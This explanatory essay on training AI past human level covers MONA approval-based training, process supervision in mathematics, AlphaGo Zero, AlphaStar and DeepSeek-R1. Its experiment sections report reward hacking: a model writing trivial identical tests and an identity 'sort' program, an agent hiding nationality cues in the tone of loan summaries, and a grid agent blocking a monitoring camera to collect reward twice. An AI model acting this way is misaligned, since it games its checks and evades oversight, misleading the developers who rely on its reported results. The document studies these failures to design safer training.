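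### Why the agent does at least as well as the expert

Farquhar and colleagues prove in Theorem B.4 that, under ideal conditions, the approved agent never does worse than the expert whose play the approval is based on. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s and then letting the expert play to the end. If the overseer forecasts perfectly how well the expert would do after each action, then r(s, a) + A(s, a) equals Q(s, a), and the agent picks the action with the highest Q in every situation.

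If the expert takes action a with probability h(a), her own value is an average over her choices:

V(s) = Σ h(a) Q(s, a)

The largest of a set of numbers is at least as large as any average of them, so

max Q(s, a) ≥ V(s)

This means that if the agent chooses one action and then hands over to the expert, the expected return is at least as high as if the expert had played throughout. The same inequality holds in whatever situation the first action leads to, so letting the agent choose the second action as well can't lower the expected return either. The same argument applies to each later action, up to the last. When the agent makes every choice, its value is therefore at least V(s) from every starting situation s.

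Farquhar and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. They describe MONA as a "1-step improvement" over the expert and imitation as a "0-step" one. At each decision, a MONA agent chooses the action that would be best if the expert handled everything afterwards.

This makes a large difference at the cyclist's junction, where a perfect copy of her needs another 15.6 minutes on average. If she knows how long her own rides take by each route, she will forecast 12 minutes for the canal path, and the program will take it every day. She already has the knowledge this requires, but she doesn't act on it most mornings.

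If an expert doesn't play perfectly, there is always some situation in which a single different choice would help, and the agent will find it. But the agent can miss a good plan that requires several unfamiliar choices in a row.

### Four moves

Suppose a player has four moves to choose from. The table shows each move's actual value if the human plays on afterwards, its actual value if the best possible player does, and the overseer's forecast of the value when the human plays on.

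| Move | Worth if the human plays on | Worth under best play | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's usual move | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A second move | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A third move | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| A fourth move | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Setting the fourth move aside for now, behaviour cloning plays the usual move and gets 5. Approval selects the second move, which has the highest forecast, and gets 7. A full search over outcomes finds the third move and its follow-up, and gets 10. Approval does not select the third move because the human would not know how to continue, so it really is a bad move for her.

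If the overseer could forecast the value of each move under best play, she would give the third move a 10, and the agent would play it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent given such ideal approval plays optimally, which is reassuring about the method. But an overseer who can make those forecasts can already play nearly optimally herself.

Another possibility is to repeat the procedure. In theory, the trained agent has improved on the human in every situation, including those that follow the third move. If the follow-up needs only one choice better than the human's, the agent has already learned to make it. In a second round of training, the overseer could then forecast how the agent would play on, instead of the human, and the third move would be worth 10. Enough rounds lead to optimal play. But from the second round on, the overseer has to accurately forecast the play of an agent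 that is better than the human.

Now add the fourth move, which is worth 1 and which the overseer takes for an 8. The agent plays it and gets 1, far below the 5 it would have got by copying. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the forecasts are correct. A weaker guarantee survives if they are never wrong by more than some amount δ. The agent might then choose a move the overseer overrates by δ over one she underrates by δ, so each choice can cost up to 2δ. Over T steps,

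V(agent) ≥ V(expert) − 2δT

which for a long task isn't much comfort unless δ is small.

An agent that copies a human is not affected by her mistakes about moves she never plays. Those mistakes become dangerous when an agent searches for moves she would rate highly. Suppose one move in a thousand is bad but looks excellent to her. An agent that considers ten independent moves has about a 1% chance of finding at least one such move, while an agent that considers five thousand has about a 99% chance. The more thoroughly an agent searches for steps she would approve, the more likely it is to find one she would approve by mistake.

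### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on short programming problems. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and told it to act as a bad programmer, because without that instruction it was too good at such problems for training to improve it much. The model first wrote ten tests for the problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

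Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than MONA on this reward, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests not used in training. When asked to sort a list after about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function.

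The approved agent scored lower on the measured reward, as it almost has to, but did better on what the developers cared about, because the measured reward was a poor one. Developers who could train on the high-quality tests would have had less need for approval. The problems were also basic, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether approval can help an agent outperform skilled people.

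Filan asked Lindner why the MONA model didn't also write trivial tests, since a trivial test is correct. Lindner thinks the rating model, although told to check correctness, probably also rated more comprehensive tests slightly higher. He considers this a reasonable stand-in for a human overseer who can't evaluate tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones weird. If he is right, even a vague sense of what good work looks like was enough to steer the agent away from trivial tests.

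In a second experiment, the MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent because it did what its designers wanted. Each agent summarized loan applications and then accepted or rejected them based on its summaries, gaining a point for each correct decision and losing one for each wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. They wanted the agent to ignore nationality. Without using it, an agent could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision, which is about what the MONA agent scored. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding clues to nationality in the tone of its summaries.

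One experiment tested how good the forecasts need to be. An agent on a small grid has to push a box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. The approval came from the values of a policy that does the job properly, with random noise added. When the agent optimized only one step at a time, it did the job less reliably as the noise increased. Letting it optimize over a few more steps made up for much of this. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well at some number of steps without blocking the camera.

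Developers can choose that number. An agent with a horizon of M steps counts the real rewards over those steps and relies on approval for everything after that. With a long enough horizon, it would find the third move in the table by itself. Looking further ahead usually helps, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the plan that looks best over two steps turns out badly later.

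The approval in the grid experiment came from a policy that already solved the task, and a real overseer won't have one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with predictions from simple classifiers trained on sampled runs to tell the intended behaviour from cheating. The original experiment's released data show that the agent with perfect approval did the job as intended in 99.9% of runs. Heath's best agent with learned approval did so in 11.9%. It never blocked the camera to cheat, but it failed so often that it had little opportunity to.

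This result is weak evidence of a severe loss in performance, because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each configuration only once. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training. Longer training might bring the agent close to the original's performance, or it might teach the agent to exploit errors in the classifiers, as in the case of the fourth move. The experiment doesn't show which would happen.

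### Would anyone have approved Move 37?

Farquhar and colleagues accept that, almost by definition, MONA earns less of the measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. They think an agent trained this way would have had great trouble finding AlphaGo's Move 37, and might never have found it, because people didn't foresee what the move would achieve.

Filan, who follows computer Go, isn't sure that Move 37 is a good example. In the recording of the match, he noticed that Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he came back to the board, rather than treating it as a mistake. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand it reasonably well once they had seen it. Filan thinks a strong amateur would not have rated the move highly, but a top professional of the time might have. He finds some of the openings that Go programs introduced more convincing examples. A person may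 see nothing good in such an opening until they have played it out for ten moves or so and found that their planned replies don't work. Ten moves is still a small part of a game that typically lasts about 200.

He suggests an experiment to replace much of this speculation: train a Go program with approval based on the value estimates of a player of good amateur strength, and measure how much stronger than that player the program becomes. Lindner liked the proposal. He expects that such a program would miss some exceptional moves but might still become much stronger than people if the approval were good enough. He also suggests that a team of experts could debate a move before rating it.

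The Go experiment would test the ceiling much better than the programming problems do. The theorem implies only that the trained program would be at least as strong as the amateur, not how much stronger it would be.

### How much an overseer can judge

Steven Byrnes doubts that an AI that imitates people can keep learning as people do, and he has a related objection to process-based training. He argues that an overseer can approve only what she knows enough to judge, so her knowledge limits what the agent can do.

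An agent might invent linear algebra while working for an overseer who has never heard of it, then propose computing the eigenvectors of a matrix as the next step in analysing some data. The overseer can't tell whether this is sensible. If she rejects the proposal, the agent loses a powerful method. If she approves it because the agent's odd proposals have worked well before, she is judging it by past outcomes, and the agent's steps no longer have to make sense to her.

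The usual reply is that judging is easier than generating. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they discuss what the overseer should forecast. She could approve a step if she expects it would help her finish the task herself. They regard this as one of the safest options but probably too conservative, because she has to be able to carry out the whole plan. Or she could forecast how useful the step will be if the agent continues, which she may be able to do even if she couldn't continue herself. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases. In the four-move example, she could then rate the third move highly if she saw that the agent had a good follow-up.

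Lindner supports the reply with his experience of research proposals. He often reads a student's proposal and thinks someone should definitely do this, although he would not have come up with it. He concludes that an agent trained on his approval could become much better at research than he is, and that one trained on the approval of better researchers could become better still.

This is a fair point about proposals from students, who mostly share his concepts and work on problems he knows. It answers Byrnes only as long as the agent's ideas stay close enough to the overseer's for her to understand them. If the agent invents linear algebra, she lacks the concepts to follow it, and judging its steps is hardly easier than generating them. The agent could teach her, and Farquhar and colleagues allow it to explain a step before she rates it, though they warn that explanations can make it easier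 to win approval for a bad step. Teaching also takes time, and she might need a course in linear algebra before she could judge the next step. Other proposals give the overseer AI help, so that she can judge more than she could alone.

She could also ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But good forecasts combined with poor understanding are a bigger problem here than her ignorance. A market might correctly predict that a step will lead to a high reward without revealing that the reward will come from cheating. If she approves the step because of that prediction, she reintroduces the incentives that MONA was meant to remove.

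### Judging steps in mathematics

In mathematics, people can often tell whether a step is sound, and researchers have compared feedback on steps, called process supervision, with feedback on answers. Process supervision differs from MONA because developers commonly still train the model to maximize the total reward over all steps, so an early step can earn credit for setting up a later one.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Models trained only on whether the final answer was right gave wrong answers about as often as models trained on worked steps, and they needed less labelling. But they more often reached a right answer by faulty reasoning. The best systems, which also used learned models to score solutions, lowered the rate of wrong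 answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with a right answer, the share containing a reasoning error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

Some of this improvement didn't require labels for steps. When a scoring model was trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right, its scores for individual steps largely matched people's judgments, probably because bad reasoning is one of the best signs of a wrong answer on simple problems.

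In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems, from a collection of competition questions called MATH. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps from 75,000 model-written solutions as good, bad or neutral. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model, which learned only from final answers.

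They then had a language model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and used each reward model to pick one. The process model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome model for 72.4%. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. On 224 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the main comparison is not perfectly fair, but the process model also did better in a smaller, better controlled experiment.

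People's step labels were therefore better feedback than the answer key, at least for picking out correct solutions. However, Lightman and colleagues didn't use the feedback to train the model that wrote the solutions. That model could already produce every solution the process model chose, so the improvement came entirely from selection.

Labelling 800,000 steps is expensive, so later work looked for ways to avoid it. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a model finish a solution several times from a given step and scored the step by how often the answer was right. This estimates Q, with the model in place of the expert. It is much cheaper than human labelling, but the score depends on outcomes, and a mistaken step can score well if the model tends to recover from it. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such methods for MONA because a step no longer has to make sense to anyone.

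The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and decided against them. Later that year it returned to judging reasoning, this time scoring each proof as a whole. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) argues that a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was right, and that many tasks, such as proving a theorem, have no final answer to check.

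Shao and colleagues first trained a language model as a grader. It reads a proof, describes any problems, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Its reward depends on how closely its score matches that of human experts. Because it could give the right score while describing faults that don't exist, a second grader checks whether the faults are real. They then trained another model to write proofs that score well. This model also assesses its own proof and is rewarded for doing so accurately, which creates an incentive to find and fix errors before submitting the proof.

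The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computation on each. On the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 points out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. Experts' judgements of proofs had helped to train a system that, under these conditions, wrote better proofs than the best contestants. This is good evidence that judging is easier than generating, although the experts did not compete and some of them might have done very well. In the later rounds of training, repeated runs of the grader models replaced the experts, so human approval influenced the system only through models that had learned from it.

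A finished proof is also unusually easy to approve, because all the reasons are on the page and a reader can check each line without forecasting anything. The opening of a Go game or the first month of a research project is good or bad because of what comes later, so the overseer has to predict what it will lead to. The grader of a proof also sees only the finished text. As long as the proof holds up, the grader doesn't judge what the model tried along the way, including approaches that no mathematician would recognize.

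## Searching over outcomes in games, with and without human data

Copying and approval both depend on people: someone has to have taken a step already, or has to see that it is good. Many researchers think this excludes the best methods, which a system can find only by trying things and keeping what works. As a list of premises, the argument is:

1. Records of human behaviour contain only methods that people have used.
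2. For many tasks, better methods exist.
3. An overseer can't approve a method if she can't evaluate it.
4. Only results can reveal such methods.

If all four hold, a system has to search over outcomes to become much better than people. The search also has to be open-ended, so that nobody decides in advance which methods are allowed.

The first two premises are fairly easy to accept, although an AI that copies many people can combine their knowledge in ways that none of them has. The last two are more doubtful. People can often evaluate a method they would never have found, and they can sometimes work out that a method is good before anyone tries it, as engineers did with the James Webb telescope.

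### From built-in knowledge to human data

Ought's phrase about the bitter lesson comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looks back on 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs objected that people don't play that way. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

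Sutton criticizes building in knowledge by hand, which is different from having a system learn it by copying. He counts speech recognition systems, which learned from huge training sets, as a success for his view. A language model that copies much of the internet also uses a general method and a great deal of computation. His essay therefore supports both search and learning, and gives little reason to think that learning from human data has a ceiling.

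Silver and Sutton (2025) make that further claim in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver worked on AlphaGo and its successors at DeepMind. He and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they think it probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They argue that new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people understand and so can't be in the data.

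They also object to using approval as a reward, which they call human prejudgement. They write that it usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater underrates. They would instead use grounded rewards, which come from the agent's environment. A person can still supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, but an expert's rating of the recipe isn't grounded.

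To support the fourth premise, Silver and Sutton imagine agents trained on human thought from earlier periods. An agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. To get beyond each way of thinking, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and revise their principles.

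This is a good argument for letting an agent test its ideas against the world, but that doesn't require outcome rewards. An overseer can approve an experiment because she sees what it would test, even if she can't predict the result. The agent can then read the result and propose the next step, which she can also judge. Much of physics developed roughly this way, with people persuading each other at each stage. Outcome search is needed only to find methods that work even though nobody can explain beforehand why they should.

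### How AlphaGo Zero learns

DeepMind tested part of the argument by training the same neural network design on human games and on games that the program played against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero. Unlike the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, it learned nothing from human games.

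AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and gives a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its weights start out random, so these numbers are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations. It makes 1,600 tries in about 0.4 seconds. On each try it moves down through positions it has already examined, always choosing the move with the highest value of

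Q(a) + c p(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, N(a) is the number of times it has tried the move, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely and the search has tried few times. The bonus shrinks each time the move is tried, so the choice comes to depend more on the move's average evaluation than on the network's initial rating.

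Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 1,600 tries. A familiar move with a probability of 50%, an average evaluation of 0.1 and 800 tries scores about 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, AlphaGo's estimate for Move 37, has no evaluations yet and scores 0.004, so the search doesn't try it. To avoid this, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search in self-play. If the noise raises the untried move's probability to 5%, its score rises to 2 and the search tries it. After 40 tries the bonus has fallen to about 0.05, and the search keeps trying the move only if its evaluations are good.

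The program chooses its actual move according to how often the search tried each one. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ m(a) log p(a)

where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and m(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a. (A further term keeps the weights small.) The first part teaches the network to predict the winner. The second part is the logarithmic loss of behaviour cloning, with the program's own search as the demonstrator. The search usually plays much better than the network alone, so by copying it the network improves, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

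### The human-trained network and the self-taught one

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the same match conditions.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in games from KGS, a Go server. They tested both networks on a separate collection of professional games. The human-trained network gave the highest probability to the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, and the self-taught network in 49.0%. But when each network was combined with a similar search, the self-taught player overtook the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training and became much stronger.

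The self-taught network was worse at predicting a professional's next move but better at predicting who would win the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. (One sentence in the paper has the error comparison the other way round, but the table of results is clear.)

The human-trained network had learned from amateurs, so its defeat doesn't show how well a copy of the best professionals would have played. It also used search, which a pure imitator doesn't. The experiment compares human games with self-play as training for the network inside a searching program, and self-play was clearly better.

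Silver and colleagues then trained a larger version for 40 days and 29 million games, and rated it against earlier programs. On their scale, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of the time.

| Program | Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Initial training | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Initial training | 3,739 |
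| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in 2017 | Initial training | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | None | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 Elo points above AlphaGo Master, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 87%. In a 100-game match with longer thinking times, Zero won 89 games.

AlphaGo Master is important for the first premise because it began by copying human games and still ended up far above the best human players. It used the same learning and search algorithms as AlphaGo Zero, so starting from human data didn't limit it to human-level play once it could keep improving through outcome search. Zero's 327-point lead over Master could be explained by Master's start on human games, its hand-crafted features, or its practice of finishing each evaluation by playing out quick games, as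 AlphaGo Lee had.

The last row of the table also shows that, after 40 days of training, the network without search played slightly worse than AlphaGo Fan. Looking ahead during the game raised its rating by more than 2,100 points.

### Old knowledge and new

As AlphaGo Zero trained by self-play, it went through stages that a Go teacher would recognize. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours it showed a grasp of the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive. It also found many joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals use.

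People learn early about ladders, chains of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. It also moved on from some of the joseki (standard corner sequences) it had rediscovered. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was also common in professional play, but it later played a new variation more often.

The move the program's network ranked highest matched the professional's in about half of all positions. The larger network, trained for 40 days, matched in 51.3%, slightly more than the smaller one. These results show no sign that the program moved further from human play as it became stronger, although the two networks differ in size and the test leaves out the search.

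This supports a weaker version of the second premise than people sometimes state. Better methods did exist in Go, and search found some. But search also confirmed much of what people had worked out over thousands of years, so a good part of the program's advantage may come from playing familiar kinds of moves more accurately. The figures don't show how much came from that and how much from new ideas.

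### StarCraft needed human games

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with around 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and a player can't see most of what the opponent is doing. DeepMind first trained its program, AlphaStar, by behaviour cloning on 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

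This purely supervised agent reached an average rating of 3,699 on the official online server, above 84% of players but about 2,500 points below the weakest players in its final training set. This may be partly because small errors in imitation can add up over a long game.

Vinyals and colleagues then used reinforcement learning for 44 days, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In StarCraft, simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. They therefore built a league of almost 900 earlier versions and specialist opponents, some of which trained only to exploit the main agents' weaknesses. The final agent's rating ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played. It ranked above 99.8% of players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league.

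That is a very large gain over copying, but the result is not clearly superhuman. Fewer than 200 of the roughly 90,000 active players in the comparison still ranked higher. Vinyals and colleagues also limited how fast the agent could act, which kept it from winning by speed alone. Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the team, said the agent had excellent control but "doesn't feel superhuman". An earlier version had won all ten games against Wünsch and another professional, but it played under looser restrictions, and Wünsch was not playing his usual race.

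Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the human games contributed by training agents with different amounts of human data in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of races. The table includes some of the game's built-in opponents for comparison. Its scale assigns 0 to a player that never acts and differs from the online server's scale.

| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
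| The game's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 936 |
| Behaviour cloning, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with an added reward for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was worse than the game's "very easy" opponent. Starting from a copy of human play helped a great deal, but reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the copy when nothing kept the agent close to how humans play. Penalizing it throughout training for departing from the copy added another 380. Rewarding it for building things in an order, or in a combination, taken from a human game added the last 140. AlphaStar's best results in this experiment therefore came from combining an outcome reward with means rewards.

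Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Air units could be better, but if the agent builds a few and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training teaches it not to build them. It would have to take a long series of correct actions by chance before air units helped it win. Suppose a plan works only if the agent makes ten particular choices, and an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of making each. It would carry out the plan about once in ten billion games. An agent trained to imitate human players that makes each choice half the time would carry it out about once in a thousand games, which is often enough for training to reinforce the plan.

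These experiments show only that this method, with this amount of training, failed without human data. Going by the processing speed Vinyals and colleagues report, the full run was perhaps ten to twenty times as long as these experiments. More training or better ways of exploring might have helped. But people had already found many useful plans in StarCraft, and starting from those took much less training than finding them again would have.

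### What a game supplies

According to the argument for open-ended search, such search is necessary. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples or human judgement of its moves and became far stronger than people, which shows that such search was sufficient in that game. These experiments didn't include a comparable program trained on approval, so they can't show that people would have failed to recognize good moves. The Go experiment that Filan proposed would test this more directly.

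Go also suits outcome search exceptionally well. The rules are exact, so the program knows what position each move will lead to. Games are also quick to simulate. At 0.4 seconds a move and 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games in a row would take about 12 years, but DeepMind ran them in parallel and finished in three days. Nobody could do that with drug trials or school reforms, because their results emerge only in real time.

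In Go, as in chess, the reward is the goal itself, but the designers had to choose the scoring rules carefully. They used a special set in training because the usual human rules aren't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders. StarCraft also has exact rules and a clear winner, but searching over its outcomes still needed human help.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of this kind never moved from simulated problems to reality, where tasks are open-ended and rewards seem ill-defined. They think agents able to act in the world, together with newer learning methods, can now close that gap. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from human work, learning from about a hundred thousand human proofs before generating a hundred million more by working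 with a formal proof checker. Such a checker provides much of what Go provides, including exact rules and quick answers.

For tasks with less clear-cut outcomes than games, Silver and Sutton suggest combining real-world measurements into a reward that fits the user's goal. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. These are proxies, and an agent that searches hard for ways to lower a user's heart rate could settle on drugs she doesn't need. Silver and Sutton would therefore let the user's satisfaction adjust the reward as the agent learns, so that people can correct a bad reward before it does much harm. They admit that this can't guarantee perfect alignment. It also brings back human judgement, though the user now judges after living with the results. Her feedback will catch some mistakes that approval beforehand would miss, but it won't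 catch harm she never notices, and it comes too late for harm that can't be undone.

Silver and Sutton also accept that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. But they point out that real-world experiments take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. The same delay makes outcome search less practical in the areas where they hope to use it.

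### Learning without human data outside games

Recent work on language models often claims to need no data, though this is usually true of only part of the training. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model sets itself tasks, solves them and learns from both activities, using feedback from an environment. People don't have to write the tasks, but the model has already learned from human text. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that improves at following instructions by playing against itself, and reports better results than methods that used additional data. The starting model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on text and on instructions. Both methods are closer to AlphaGo Master than to AlphaGo Zero, because the search begins from a model that has learned to imitate people.

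*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) is a closer counterpart to AlphaGo Zero. It starts with two networks with random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. A computer runs the programs, and the other network, the learner, practises predicting their output one byte at a time. The generator earns reward for programs that the learner can learn from.

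In Go, the rules supply the reward, but Cowsik and colleagues had to choose one for their generator. They first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but the generator could then score well by adding random bytes, which are maximally unpredictable and teach the learner nothing. After trying several other measures at small scale, they settled on a reward that compares the change a new program would make to the learner's weights with the direction in which those weights have been moving. Output that the learner has mastered causes almost no change, and noise pushes the weights in unrelated directions, so neither should earn much.

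Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA without training it on any of them. Its predictions improved steadily as they used more computation. A comparison system that drew its programs from a fixed distribution improved much more slowly, so the generator's choice of programs mattered. Human data played a small part, because they used the learner's performance on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

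The learner can pick up general patterns this way, such as repetition or nesting, but not particular facts about the world, because the programs have no access to them. Cowsik and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Predicting the next byte of a melody is also very different from finding a better method, so this work has not yet produced an advance over human methods like the one AlphaGo Zero made in Go.

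## Outcome training in language models: new methods or better selection

Almost all developers of language models start from human data. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of mostly human-written text. This is behaviour cloning on a very large scale, and it produces the base model. Developers then usually train it on worked examples of good answers and finally apply reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, they can reward results with little effort because a computer can compare an answer with a key or run a program against tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

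Researchers disagree about what outcome training adds. It might teach the model methods the base model lacked, much as AlphaGo Master started from human games and went far beyond them. Or it might only make the model choose more reliably among methods it already had, as a low sampling temperature did for the chess networks.

### Training on answers alone

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known attempt to train a reasoning model without human examples of reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* how DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, each with reasoning followed by an answer. An attempt earned reward for a correct answer and for keeping to that format, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

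The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each attempt with the others in its group. If r is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

A = (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Ignoring format, if a correct answer earns 1 and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, whether or not a particular token affected the result. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. A method that the model would use once in 10,000 attempts, the probability AlphaGo estimated for Move 37, would appear in only about one group in 625.

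DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Using its most common answer to each problem raised this to 86.7%. During training, its solutions grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.

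Guo and colleagues left out worked examples because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. They argue that a model required to replicate human thought is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and can't look for better ways of reasoning that no person uses.

They also decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether the models judged steps or answers. They found that in large training runs the model learns to exploit the judge's errors, and that retraining the judge takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. This is the same problem as the overrated fourth move, with a network as the judge instead of the overseer. It's a reason to distrust learned judges under heavy optimization, but weaker evidence against feedback from people who examine the steps themselves.

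DeepSeek's next model, R1, is a rough test of the suspicion about human patterns. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read. Reinforcement learning followed, then further rounds of training on examples and rewards.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the human-style examples | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
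|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese national school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

R1-Zero did better on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions, R1 did better at programming, and they scored about the same on AIME. R1 was also rewarded for sticking to one language, which Guo and colleagues say slightly lowered its performance, so the human-style examples may not be the reason it did worse on some tests. The examples didn't stop R1 from improving past the level it had reached after copying them. R1-Zero also had some human patterns, since its base model had learned from human text.

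### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% doesn't show whether the model found new methods. The base model might have been able to solve most of the same problems, but only occasionally. To find out, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

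pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

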